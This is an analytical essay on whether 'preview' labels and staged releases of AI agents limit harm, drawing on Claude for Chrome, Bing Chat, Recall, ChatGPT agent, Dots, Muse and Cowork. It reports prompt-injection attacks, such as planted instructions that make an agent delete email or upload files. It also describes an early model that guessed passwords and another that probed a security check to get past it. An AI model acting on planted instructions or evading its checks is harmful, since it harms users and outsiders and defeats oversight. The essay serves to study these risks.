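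AI companies also get more feedback than the shuttle's engineers did. Engineers could inspect the O-rings only after a shuttle returned, and Challenger was lost after just 24 flights without a failure. A vehicle with a 12% chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 5% chance of surviving that many. An agent may complete millions of tasks in a month, and its developer can change it without recalling anything. Those tasks provide strong evidence about everyday mistakes, provided that someone notices them. They provide much weaker evidence about attacks, because criminals may well study a popular agent for weaknesses, a threat the O-rings didn't face. The owner of a stolen file may also see no sign of the theft.

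AI companies resemble NASA most closely in how they make decisions. A company that measures its own product, judges the remaining risk acceptable and profits from the launch is in much the same position as NASA's project teams, though it gets less outside review. A gradual slide into treating known risks as routine is therefore plausible, but the resemblance doesn't show that one has happened.

### When staged release matters most

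Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, takes a position between the two camps. He says "staged release" has become a vague term since GPT-2 and now means little more than starting with a narrow release and using it to find and fix problems. He is somewhat sceptical that this helps much for models available only through a company's servers. He argues that most new models are only slightly better than the last, so there is no large jump in capability to spread over stages, and that a company would have little need for a staged release if it tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, left a margin for error and monitored for misuse.

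But Stein-Perlman's impression is that no company does all of this very well, and a narrow release matters more the worse a company does it. He tentatively suggests that companies first offer a new frontier model without fine-tuning (further training by customers) or powerful supporting software, or limit fuller access to trusted users or a group small enough to monitor closely. He was writing about deliberate misuse, before models showed warning signs of dangerous capabilities. He said staged release would become more important once small advances could enable catastrophe. OpenAI has since treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, so by that reasoning the case for staged release is now stronger.

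His argument supports gates and close monitoring but gives no particular reason to value a label. It also implies that a company with poor tests and weak monitoring most needs a limited release, but is also the least likely to notice what goes wrong during one.

### What the normalization claim predicts

If preview labels make known risks routine, companies would often launch with flaws they already know about. Such launches are weak evidence for the claim, because supporters of early release also expect them and companies often say they launch this way.

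The speed of repairs is more revealing. If a company had normalized a risk, it would acknowledge the flaw, partly fix it or reclassify it as less urgent, and leave the rest for months while adding features. It would still move quickly on faults that everyone recognised as emergencies, as NASA did with the fuel duct. It is therefore useful to compare how quickly the company fixes flaws it has come to accept with how quickly it fixes flaws that shock it.

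If preview labels make known risks routine, we would also expect companies to lift restrictions before they fix the problem. A company that was learning from its preview would reduce the failure rate before widening access, while one that had got used to the flaw would widen access on schedule and compare its results with the last ones it had accepted, or with whichever earlier version made them look best. ChatGPT agent's mixed results against the two versions of Operator are consistent with either.

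Finally, some labels should be permanent. Gmail kept its "Beta" logo for five years, and an agent with an unsolved security problem could keep one indefinitely. A permanent label may be accurate, so it doesn't by itself support the critics. It would support them if the company kept the word "preview" while removing the user caps, supervision and site blocks that had once limited the preview.

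## What companies learn from a limited release

Claude for Chrome is a good test of whether companies learn about safety from previews, because Anthropic set a goal for the pilot before it began. The company wanted to discover new kinds of attack and bring attack success rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the browser extension more widely, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). It argued that internal testing couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the malicious content they encounter. It planned to use the pilot's findings to improve the extension's permission controls and its classifiers, which scan for hidden instructions.

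Anthropic has since published much lower attack success rates. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the pilot.

### Results from before the pilot

The attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 11.2% in Anthropic's own tests, which used 123 attacks across 29 scenarios. In one scenario, an email contained instructions to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking. During the pilot, Anthropic relied on site permissions and requests for confirmation, and also blocked financial, adult and piracy sites.

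If Anthropic ran each attack once, the number of successes fell from 29 to about 14. With a sample this small, the true rate with safeguards could plausibly be from about 7% to 18%, and that range widens if attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic made all of these improvements before the first pilot users arrived, so they show how much a company can learn without a release.

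### A new test in November 2025

Three months later, Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and published results from a harder test. An automated attacker planted instructions in the web pages Claude was working on. It had 100 attempts at each web environment and could combine techniques known to work. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each attack succeeded. Anthropic counted only the attacks that Claude encountered, because a model that takes a different route through a website may never reach the planted text.

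Anthropic ran four models through the test, each with no safeguards, with the pilot's original safeguards and with improved ones. The attack success rates were:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

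The published drop from 23.6% to 11.2% in August and the 1.4% figure from November come from different tests, so they don't show one steady fall. The August test used a fixed list of attacks, whereas the November attacker could keep trying new combinations, and the two rates have different denominators. The similarity between 11.2% in August and 10.7% in November is a coincidence. Haiku 4.5 may also have counted some failed attacks as successes, so the true November rates could be lower.

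The original safeguards cut the success rate by more than half in the August test, but by only about a fifth for Sonnet 4 in the November test. So the fair comparison is within the November test, where the rate fell from 10.7% for Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved ones.

The 1.4% figure is a rate per attack, and an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. In a separate test of general computer use, Opus 4.5 had its safeguards on but didn't use extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. An attacker succeeded 0.32% of the time with one attempt and 14.3% of the time with 200 attempts.

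### What produced the fall

The table shows that, with Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards cut the success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 and keeping the original safeguards cut it only to 7.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the protections around the model, which included better standing instructions and a better classifier. A company can change these during a preview without training a new model, so the timing fits the claim that Anthropic learned from its pilot.

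Anthropic's explanation gives little support to that claim. The company says it trained Claude on simulated web pages containing malicious instructions and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. It also improved its classifiers and employed human experts to attack the extension, because it finds they consistently discover more creative attacks than automated systems do. It could have done all of this without customers. The November announcement doesn't describe any attack on a pilot user or give the number of incidents.

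A pilot of 1,000 people may not attract many attacks. If one user in a hundred came across a page with instructions aimed at AI agents, Claude would read ten such pages, and about one attack would succeed at the August rate of 11.2%. By comparison, Anthropic's automated attacker made between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each figure in the table.

Pilot users are a much better source of examples of harmless browsing. A classifier that flagged every page would stop every attack but make the extension useless, so Anthropic needed to know what ordinary pages and requests look like. The pilot may well have helped Anthropic reduce false alarms, but outsiders can't check because the November announcement gives no false-alarm rate.

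### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic announced the finished extension in August 2026, after about nine months in beta. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of attacks used to train models and safeguards, drawn from the company's automated attackers, outside specialists and "real-world monitoring". Real use therefore contributed some of the attacks, though Anthropic doesn't say how many or whether any dated from the release to the first 1,000 users.

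The same announcement shows how much the success rate depends on which attacks are tested. Anthropic had retired its earlier test because no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, and had replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. Opus 4.5 failed against these attacks 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards had cut its failure rate by about four-fifths in the November test, but cut it by only about a twentieth in the new one. The grading and some settings had also changed, but the August safeguards had followed a similar pattern in the November test. In both cases, the safeguards worked much better against attacks Anthropic knew about when it built them than against those in the later test.

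This supports one part of the case for previews, that a company needs to keep seeing attacks it hasn't thought of. But the attacks that exposed the weakness here came from paid professionals.

The newest safeguards stopped nearly every attack in the replacement test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 129 web environments that the company kept out of training, with ten attempts at each. With extended thinking and no safeguards, the previous model, Opus 4.8, followed the planted instructions in 31.5% of attempts and Opus 5 in 3.7%. Anthropic then added "auto mode", which screens what Claude reads and checks each action before Claude takes it. With both checks on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 and one of 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. Even with no failures in 129 environments, the true share of vulnerable environments could still be as high as about 2%.

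Anthropic had, by its own measure, reached the goal it set for the pilot, and it relaxed some of the original restrictions. Claude can now act without asking for approval each time. It can also open financial sites, which Anthropic had blocked during the pilot, but it asks permission first. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns that new attacks may emerge that the company's tests didn't cover, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes one that researchers disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in 2026.

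### Bing Chat and the users who kept talking

In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it could behave strangely in long conversations, a problem the company had missed. Microsoft (2023) released the chatbot on February 7 as a limited preview with a waitlist, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. Some early users talked to it for far longer than a search would require. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* recounts that it told one of them that he and his spouse didn't love each other, and insisted to another that the year was still 2022. Prakash (2023) reports that it told a user who turned out to be a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry".

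Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reviews the first seven days of the chatbot's limited release. Microsoft found that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in a tone the company hadn't intended. It suggested that this happened because a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people wouldn't encounter the problem and said it might add a way to restart the conversation.

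On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. The following week it raised the limits to six and 60, and by June 1 they had reached 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft identified a specific failure, had a plausible explanation for it and changed the product within days, which is what supporters of previews hope for. The limits didn't fix the model's confusion, but they kept most users from encountering it while Microsoft worked on the model.

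Microsoft said that such long conversations were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". The tests it ran may not have produced them, but a fairly small trial could have. About 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. If volunteers had behaved like the preview's users, 300 unscripted conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that long.

Microsoft had built a search tool, and it admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". Volunteers could have revealed the problem only if Microsoft had thought to let them talk about whatever they liked. Of these launches, this one gives the best evidence that real users can teach a company something it wouldn't have looked for. It also suggests that letting people use the product freely matters more than having a large number of them. Microsoft's preview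 had testers in 169 countries within a week, many more people than it needed to notice the problem.

Much of what Microsoft learned had little to do with safety. Its review of the first week also covered sports scores, broken links and slow loading, and reported that 71% of ratings were positive. Microsoft (2023) later called learning from the preview "critical to our success and ability to expand the experience to more users", without separating these lessons from the discovery about long conversations.

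### Recall and the researchers who got there first

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it on May 20, 2024, and planned to release it four weeks later as a preview on all of its new Copilot+ computers. Security specialists objected that Recall left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*. Anyone who got into the computer might have been able to read months of its owner's activity.

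Microsoft changed Recall's design before any customer received it. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company announced that it was making Recall opt-in, encrypting the search index, and requiring users to prove they were present, for instance with their face or fingerprint, before seeing their saved screens. It had already tested Recall internally. Its account of those tests describes people who liked finding old web pages and reviewing online courses, but doesn't mention the text files.

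On June 13, Microsoft also narrowed the first release of Recall to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. After another delay, they received it on November 22, and a wider roll-out began in 2025.

Outside researchers made the most important discoveries about Recall, but they didn't need a public preview to do so. Microsoft could have let them examine the software under contract. Public attention may have mattered just as much. Microsoft cited "a clear signal" from outside the company, and might have acted more slowly on a private report about a product it was about to launch.

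Microsoft gave volunteers a more suitable task in the later Insider preview. By then it had added a filter meant to stop Recall from saving credit card details, passwords and identification numbers. In *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), the company asked testers to report sensitive information that the filter had missed in their language or country. Formats for such information vary around the world, so a large and varied group of testers can find gaps that a team in one office would miss. Microsoft also invited security researchers to examine the new design and offered rewards for finding flaws.

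At the start of that preview, Microsoft warned testers of a flaw it hadn't fixed. If a user set Recall to ignore a website, Recall might still save the site when the user opened it in a split screen in Microsoft's Edge browser. Microsoft didn't need testers to find this flaw, but it could have learned from their reports how often it occurred.

Engineers already knew how to fix Recall's original weakness, by encrypting files and checking the user's identity, so Microsoft could fix it permanently once researchers had reported it. A single report of a prompt injection doesn't make a lasting fix possible, so Recall is a poor guide to how quickly a preview could make a browser agent secure.

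### What ChatGPT agent inherited from Operator

OpenAI had six months of experience with Operator's research preview when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It said it was "expanding on robust controls" from that preview and adding protections for new risks, including those from a larger number of users and from the agent's terminal, a tool for running code. OpenAI restricted the terminal's internet access. It also turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't use the agent to steal information from past conversations.

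The controls that carried over included requests for confirmation, monitoring for prompt injection and "Watch Mode", which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. OpenAI had used all three since Operator launched in January. It may have kept them because they worked well in the preview, or simply because it had no reason to remove them. The system card gives no example of an incident with an Operator user that led to a new safeguard.

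OpenAI says where some of its tests came from. Specialist testers identified the scenarios for its main test of prompt injection in the visual browser, and OpenAI made up the examples for a text-based version. Outside security firms also attacked the agent, and OpenAI's staff looked for ways to make it leak data. For harmful requests such as harassment, OpenAI used a set of conversations "representative of production data", meaning they resembled real use of its products. Such a set can turn experience with customers into a test, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the conversations came from Operator.

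The new agent refused at least one kind of risky request less often than its predecessors did. When testers asked it to do high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, it refused 89% of the time, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the later version. If OpenAI learned from the preview how to make its agent refuse these tasks, the new model did not fully reflect that.

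OpenAI expected to keep learning after the launch. It said it might later relax Watch Mode, the terminal restrictions and the block on memory. For Watch Mode, it mentioned "what we learn from deployment". It didn't say what evidence would justify a change.

### Which discoveries needed a release

Microsoft most clearly needed ordinary users to discover that people would talk to Bing for hours. It probably also needed them to test Recall's filter, because the filter had to recognise so many kinds of information. Researchers found the flaw in Recall's storage without a customer release, and the attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their tests came mostly from specialists and automated systems. The evidence that previews help is therefore stronger for unexpected uses and ordinary mistakes than for deliberate attacks, even though Anthropic gave prompt injection as its main reason for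 limiting Claude for Chrome.

Asking users what went wrong also has limits. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had its own staff and selected outsiders try early versions. Both groups complained about overconfident claims and invented data, and staff also disliked a condescending tone. Anthropic concluded that none of this feedback on the model's character and behaviour was "fully novel" compared with what it knew from earlier models.

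Anthropic's internal automated monitoring of staff use and some test sessions detected more alarming behaviour. During one test, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and guessed common passwords to try to get back in. Another time, a security check wrongly blocked the model's work, and the model ran its own copy of the check to find out how to get past it. Anthropic caught both failures without involving customers, and OpenAI similarly found unwanted behaviour during its internal trial of a model for long tasks. A company that relies on customers to notice and report such behaviour is unlikely to learn much about it from a preview.

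The most useful missing figure is the number of incidents per user or per session. Anthropic's announcements of its extension's beta and general release don't include it, and neither does OpenAI's account of the safeguards in ChatGPT agent. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic breaks down its attack success rates by product type, number of attempts and safeguards, which is more detail than most developers offer. But those rates measure how often attacks work in tests, not how many customers have faced one.

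The gap is understandable. A company may not know about every successful attack, since a stolen file can leave no trace, and OpenAI withholds details of specific attacks to avoid giving future attackers a guide. But a simple count of attacks would not reveal the techniques used. Anthropic has already published a similar figure, reporting that Opus 5 tried to get around safety checks or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored internally. A comparable figure for a preview, along with the number of attacks that were new to the company, would show whether customers were finding anything its own testers had missed.

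Anthropic could also measure how much real use has contributed to its defences. It could train one set of safeguards on its whole library of attacks and another on the same library without the attacks found through real-world monitoring, then test both on attacks that neither had seen. If the second set let many more attacks through, real use would have made the extension safer. If the two performed about equally well, Anthropic could have got the same protection from its own testers.

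## How far the gates limit exposure

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview", but the label did nothing to limit exposure. Anyone in a supported country could sign up, and Altman announced five days later that a million people had done so.

The lack of a gate mattered less for the first ChatGPT than it would for an agent. The chatbot couldn't browse the web, read email or take actions, so most of its mistakes did no damage until a person relied on them. An agent can send an email or make a purchase itself. Companies have since put gates on many of the agents they launched, but those gates varied widely in how many people they kept out and how long they lasted.

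### A developer mode for anyone who pays

ChatGPT's developer mode, which OpenAI launched in 2025, connects ChatGPT to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to use other software. ChatGPT can then change things in those services as well as read from them. In an OpenAI demonstration described by VentureBeat, ChatGPT refunded a customer through the payment company Stripe and notified the customer with a Slack message. OpenAI calls the feature "powerful but dangerous" and "intended for developers who understand how to safely configure and test apps" in *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

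The eligibility rules are much looser than that description suggests. Any Plus subscriber, at $20 a month, can turn the mode on in the settings, as can people with Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* also describes the mode as a beta. The feature has two cautionary labels, but its main gate is a subscription that many people already have for other reasons.

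The user has to supply the address of a server that runs the outside service, which probably keeps out people who have no interest in the feature. But anyone can paste in an address from an online guide, and someone may have set up that server to steal data, which is one of the risks OpenAI mentions.

ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything, unless the user has told it to remember an earlier approval for the rest of the conversation. It treats a tool as able to change data unless the connected app has tagged the tool "read-only", so a malicious app could presumably give a harmful tool that tag and avoid the check. A developer might know to look for a false tag, but most other Plus subscribers, who can use the mode on the same terms, wouldn't.

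### From 1,000 users to 3 million installs

Claude for Chrome had a much tighter gate at first. On August 26, 2025, Anthropic opened its research preview to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 to $200 a month, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Others could join a waitlist, and Anthropic planned to admit them gradually, so the number of users may have passed 1,000 well before the pilot ended.

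About three months later, Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber and started calling it a beta. It had more than 3 million listed installs by March 2026 and remained a beta until August. The cap therefore lasted at most a quarter of the year the extension spent under a preview label. Nearly all of the growth came during the beta, although that word might suggest a small trial.

OpenAI kept its price gate on browser agents for longer. About six months after launching Operator, it made ChatGPT agent, which had similar abilities, available to Pro, Plus and Team users from launch day (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*). This cut the minimum price from $200 a month to $20.

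### The personal agents of 2026

In September and October 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a personal agent that works in the background and acts through its owner's accounts. The products were similar, but the companies restricted access in very different ways.

Meta's agent, Muse, had the weakest gate. Meta released it free in the United States and Canada on September 8. The company called it "Built for Everyone" in the headline of *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) and described it as "secure, private". Three weeks later it added a version for small businesses (*The Future Is for Everyone*, Meta, 2026). By October 21, people had set up more than 10 million Muse agents, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is roughly one for every 38 people in the two countries.

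Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel, but people mostly use it to shop, and their average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits because people were spending more than either company had expected. If those limits applied to individual users, raising them also raised the maximum cost of a mistaken or fraudulent purchase.

*ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Muse runs in what Meta calls a "Secure VM", an isolated environment meant to keep users' data private. Such an environment may reduce the damage from an attack, but it doesn't affect how many people are exposed to one.

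OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, on September 29. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything", an unusual description for an experiment, but access was narrower than that suggests. A Dot on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which started at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI also restricted what the agents could do. Each Dot has its own computer and works only in the apps its owner connects. Owners can write rules about what it may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

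Anthropic was the only one of the three to use both a preview label and a waitlist. In October it offered Claude Duet as a research preview to US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Duet never directly sees passwords and checks with its owner before acting on their behalf.

The price gate on Dots lasted nine weeks. Altman said OpenAI set it because the agents needed a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*) and opened them to all Plus subscribers on December 2.

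By then, OpenAI was mostly talking about cost. It told reporters that Pro users had helped to make Dots more reliable and capable, but it credited the wider release to models that use less computing power. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of the new models costs about a seventh as much as the original on harder everyday tasks. A gate set because of cost protects the people it keeps out as well as one set for safety, but it is likely to open when the product becomes cheaper to run, whether or not the product has become safer. AI has been getting cheaper very quickly, so such a gate may not last long.

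OpenAI also gave Dots new capabilities on the day it widened access. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States could approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, and Dots could sign in to websites with a password manager. An attacker who took control of an agent could therefore do more with it. A company that wanted to learn how safely Plus subscribers used Dots might have made these changes one at a time.

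Regulatory approval was another gate in Europe, and it delayed Dots there until December, Ortiz reports. Europeans on the Pro plan therefore waited nine weeks longer than Americans on the same plan. OpenAI gained some experience from the US launch before its agents reached Europe, but it had not chosen to stage the release that way.

### How total harm grows with the number of users

Anthropic's test of November 2025 allows a rough comparison of Claude for Chrome's pilot with its beta. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time with the pilot's model and safeguards, and 1.4% of the time with the best new model and safeguards. If every user met exactly one such attack, about 107 would succeed among the 1,000 pilot users and about 42,000 among 3 million beta users. That is some 390 times as many, because the number of users grew by a factor of 3,000 while the success rate fell by a factor of nearly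 eight.

Most users probably never meet such an attack, so the next table shows what happens as attacks become rarer.

| Share of users who meet one attack | Expected successes in the pilot | Expected successes in the beta |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 42,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 42 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 1 in 42,000 | less than 0.01 | 1 |

The beta would produce no more than 107 successful attacks only if at most one user in about 390 encountered an attack. It would produce just one if only about 71 of the 3 million users did. Attacks may have been that rare, given how little prompt injection OpenAI had seen from real attackers by late 2025, but the low total would then depend on how often attackers try, which Anthropic doesn't control.

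Better safeguards alone couldn't have made up for the growth in users. If every user faced one attack, the success rate would have had to fall to about one in 28,000 to keep the total at 107 successful attacks.

The same numbers look much better for an individual user. Someone who encountered an attack during the pilot had about a one in nine chance of becoming a victim, compared with about one in 71 under the later safeguards. The extension can also benefit three million people, up from 1,000 in the pilot, so a larger total of successful attacks doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to expand. But more people can be harmed even as the attack success rate falls, and a company that publishes only the rate leaves out how many people are harmed.

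Several of the inputs are uncertain. People can install an extension and never open it, so installs aren't the same as active users. Muse gives some idea of the gap, since Zuckerberg said that a quarter of the people who had set up an agent used it daily. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal figures from a few weeks after the launch, puts the number who used Muse in some way each week at more than 4 million. If only a quarter of Claude for Chrome's installs represented active users, the beta's total would drop to 10,500, still nearly 100 times the pilot's.

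The attackers in the test weren't typical either. An ordinary scammer who copies a trick from a forum would probably do worse than Anthropic's automated attacker, and a skilled professional might do much better. When Anthropic later used stronger attacks, the November safeguards failed 16.7% of the time. At that rate, if each of 3 million users were attacked once, about 500,000 attacks would succeed. The pilot's safeguards would presumably have done no better against those attacks. The beta's total number of successful attacks might then be closer to 3,000 times the pilot's, because better safeguards would offset little of the growth in users.

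The estimate also assumes that one successful attack never leads to another. Suppose instead that a hijacked agent forwards the malicious instructions to everyone its owner writes to. Each success then leads to an average of

*c* × *a* × *p*

new ones, where *c* is the number of contacts, *a* is the share of them whose agents read the message, and *p* is the attack success rate. If the result is above one, the attack spreads. With 100 contacts and a success rate of 1.4%, it would spread only if more than 70% of contacts used such an agent. At 10.7% the threshold falls to about 9%, and at 16.7% to about 6%. Muse's 4 million weekly users are only about 1% of the population of the United States and Canada, well below all three thresholds, and agents that ask before sending email would slow an attack further. But a cap on users does more than reduce the number of separate victims. It also keeps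 *a* low while the company works on *p*, and this benefit disappears if agents become as common as email.

### People who never opted in

When a user gives an agent access to a mailbox, the agent can read messages from people who never agreed to use it. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and was impressed by the agent's work. Newton's Dot turned down an invitation to appear on a radio show because it clashed with his schedule. It also drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and looked through lease and budget documents to help complete a form for an insurance broker.

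A cap on users limits this exposure, but the agents can also read messages from people who aren't users. If each of 1,000 users exchanges email with 100 different people, the agents can read messages from up to 100,000 others. Once an agent is widespread, it becomes hard to avoid. If 1% of people let an agent read their mail, someone who declines every preview but writes to 100 people chosen at random still has about a 63% chance of sending a message that an agent can read.

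OpenAI's plans for Dots would expose more outsiders to the agents. Each Dot will get its own email address, so its owner can forward a thread to it or copy it in. OpenAI is also working on letting Dots join meetings to take notes and answer their owners' questions privately. Everyone else in the meeting would be exposed to whatever the agent did with those notes. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes rearranging shifts for a volunteer event among its everyday uses. If the agent gets a shift wrong, a volunteer may turn up at the wrong time, even though only the organiser saw a confirmation request.

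Colleagues are in a similar position, and some may not get to choose even for themselves. According to OpenAI's December 2 announcement, Dots are enabled by default for organisations on the Enterprise plan. Ortiz describes a free trial that runs until January 13, after which OpenAI will turn them on by default. On either account, the organisation has to act to keep them off. An employee who never creates a Dot may still share a calendar, a folder or a customer database with someone who does. OpenAI warns that a wrong action in developer mode can accidentally destroy, alter or share data, and in a workplace that data often belongs to a whole team.

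An agent that browses like a person can visit a shop's site, fill in forms, start refund requests and compare prices even if the shop never agreed to deal with agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, acknowledged that some businesses were wary of losing their direct relationship with customers. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard for how personal agents deal securely with a business's own agents. Shops that adopted the standard would have chosen to take part, but Li expects adoption to be uneven, and in the meantime agents can still visit shops that haven't adopted it.

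Some controls protect outsiders. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent handling email is "constantly deciding where information should go", and it built a classifier for Duet that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. This check can protect a correspondent's secrets as well as the owner's. Asking the owner to confirm an action protects outsiders less, because the owner may care less about a stranger's privacy than the stranger does.

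Limits on what an agent may do with other people's information could give outsiders more protection. A company could stop an agent from forwarding a received message to a new address, or have it identify itself when it replies. The company could also count harm to outsiders separately when deciding whether to widen access. A low rate of complaints from users wouldn't be enough to show that outsiders are safe, because a bookkeeper whose figures went to the wrong client may not know that an agent sent them, or where to complain.

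### Careful users or heavy ones

The estimate for Claude for Chrome treats all users alike, but gates affect who joins as well as how many. A price of $100 or $200 a month might favour professionals with good reason to learn how an agent works, but it might equally favour people who use one all day. According to Forlini, OpenAI describes its Pro subscribers as "the power user audience" and "really eager early adopters", which suggests enthusiasm but not caution.

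Heavy users help a trial because they run more tasks and find more faults. They also give attackers more opportunities, since their agents read more pages and probably connect to more accounts. If the 1,000 people in the Chrome pilot each used the extension ten times as much as a later user, they would be exposed to about as many attacks as 10,000 ordinary users. That is still far fewer than 3 million, so a strict cap limits exposure well whoever gets in. Heavy use weakens a price gate more, because a price doesn't cap the number of customers.

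Technical interest isn't a reliable sign of caution either, as Willison's habits with his own coding agents show. A programmer is more likely to recognise a suspicious command, but may also approve more actions without reading them, out of confidence or impatience. People can also pay for a plan without understanding its riskiest feature, and once they have paid, they can start using an agent with little thought. Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, clicked on the Dot tab at random, set one up and began to receive its suggestions without entering anything else. She was delighted with the result.

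If early users are more careful than later ones, a company may widen access based on results that won't hold for later users. Suppose that Pro subscribers catch nine out of ten harmful actions when a Dot asks for confirmation, and Plus subscribers catch five. The share of harmful actions that get through would rise from 10% to 50%, so harm per task would be five times higher with the same agent. If early users are less careful, their results would overstate the danger to everyone else.

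OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers before opening them to all, so it could have compared how often people on each plan rejected a proposed action, connected a bank account or reported a mistake. Even a small difference in behaviour could affect a lot of people if Dots become the mass-market product that Altman has said to expect, since 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products each week, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Companies that vet applicants for their most capable models can ask about such behaviour in advance, but a company that limits access by price has to measure it after customers get access, ideally before lowering the price.

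## Whether known flaws are fixed while a feature is in preview

How long a company takes to fix a reported flaw is one test of the claim that preview labels make known risks routine. Repair times are fairly easy to check because security researchers often publish when they reported a flaw, how the company replied and when any fix came out. The record for Anthropic is unusually full because several teams have examined Cowork and the company's Chrome extension. Most of these researchers work for firms that sell protection for browsers or AI agents, so they have a reason to make each flaw sound alarming, though dates are harder to exaggerate.

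### Cowork's launch with a known flaw

Johann Rehberger reported the flaw on October 25, 2025, when it affected Claude's chat service. Claude could run code there in an environment that blocked most of the internet but allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers. Hidden instructions in a document could therefore make Claude upload a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the flaw a model safety issue. Five days later, it confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed this one. Rehberger had also suggested letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account as a fix.

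The flaw had still not been fixed on January 12, 2026, when Anthropic launched Cowork with the same weakness. Two days later, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which Cowork sent out a loan document containing partial Social Security numbers without asking the user for approval. The main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting prompt injection, to send out customer records, so using a stronger model did not remove the need to fix the environment.

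Anthropic then said it would update the virtual machine, the sealed-off environment in which Cowork runs code (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) linked to on May 30, describes the fix. Software inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and rejects any that carry someone else's key. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October. Pluto Security's outside examination of Cowork, *Inside Claude Cowork*, also found a program that intercepts this traffic.

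Anthropic doesn't say when it made the repair. The best available date comes from a blog, Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, which reports a partial update in mid-February. If that date is right, the repair came about 113 days after Rehberger's report and about five weeks after the launch.

Anthropic's account lists the episode under the heading "Risk we missed". That fairly describes the original design, but the company had had Rehberger's report for 79 days by the time of the launch. It also opened Cowork to its $20 plan two days after PromptArmor's demonstration, before any known fix. Critics of preview labels would predict both decisions.

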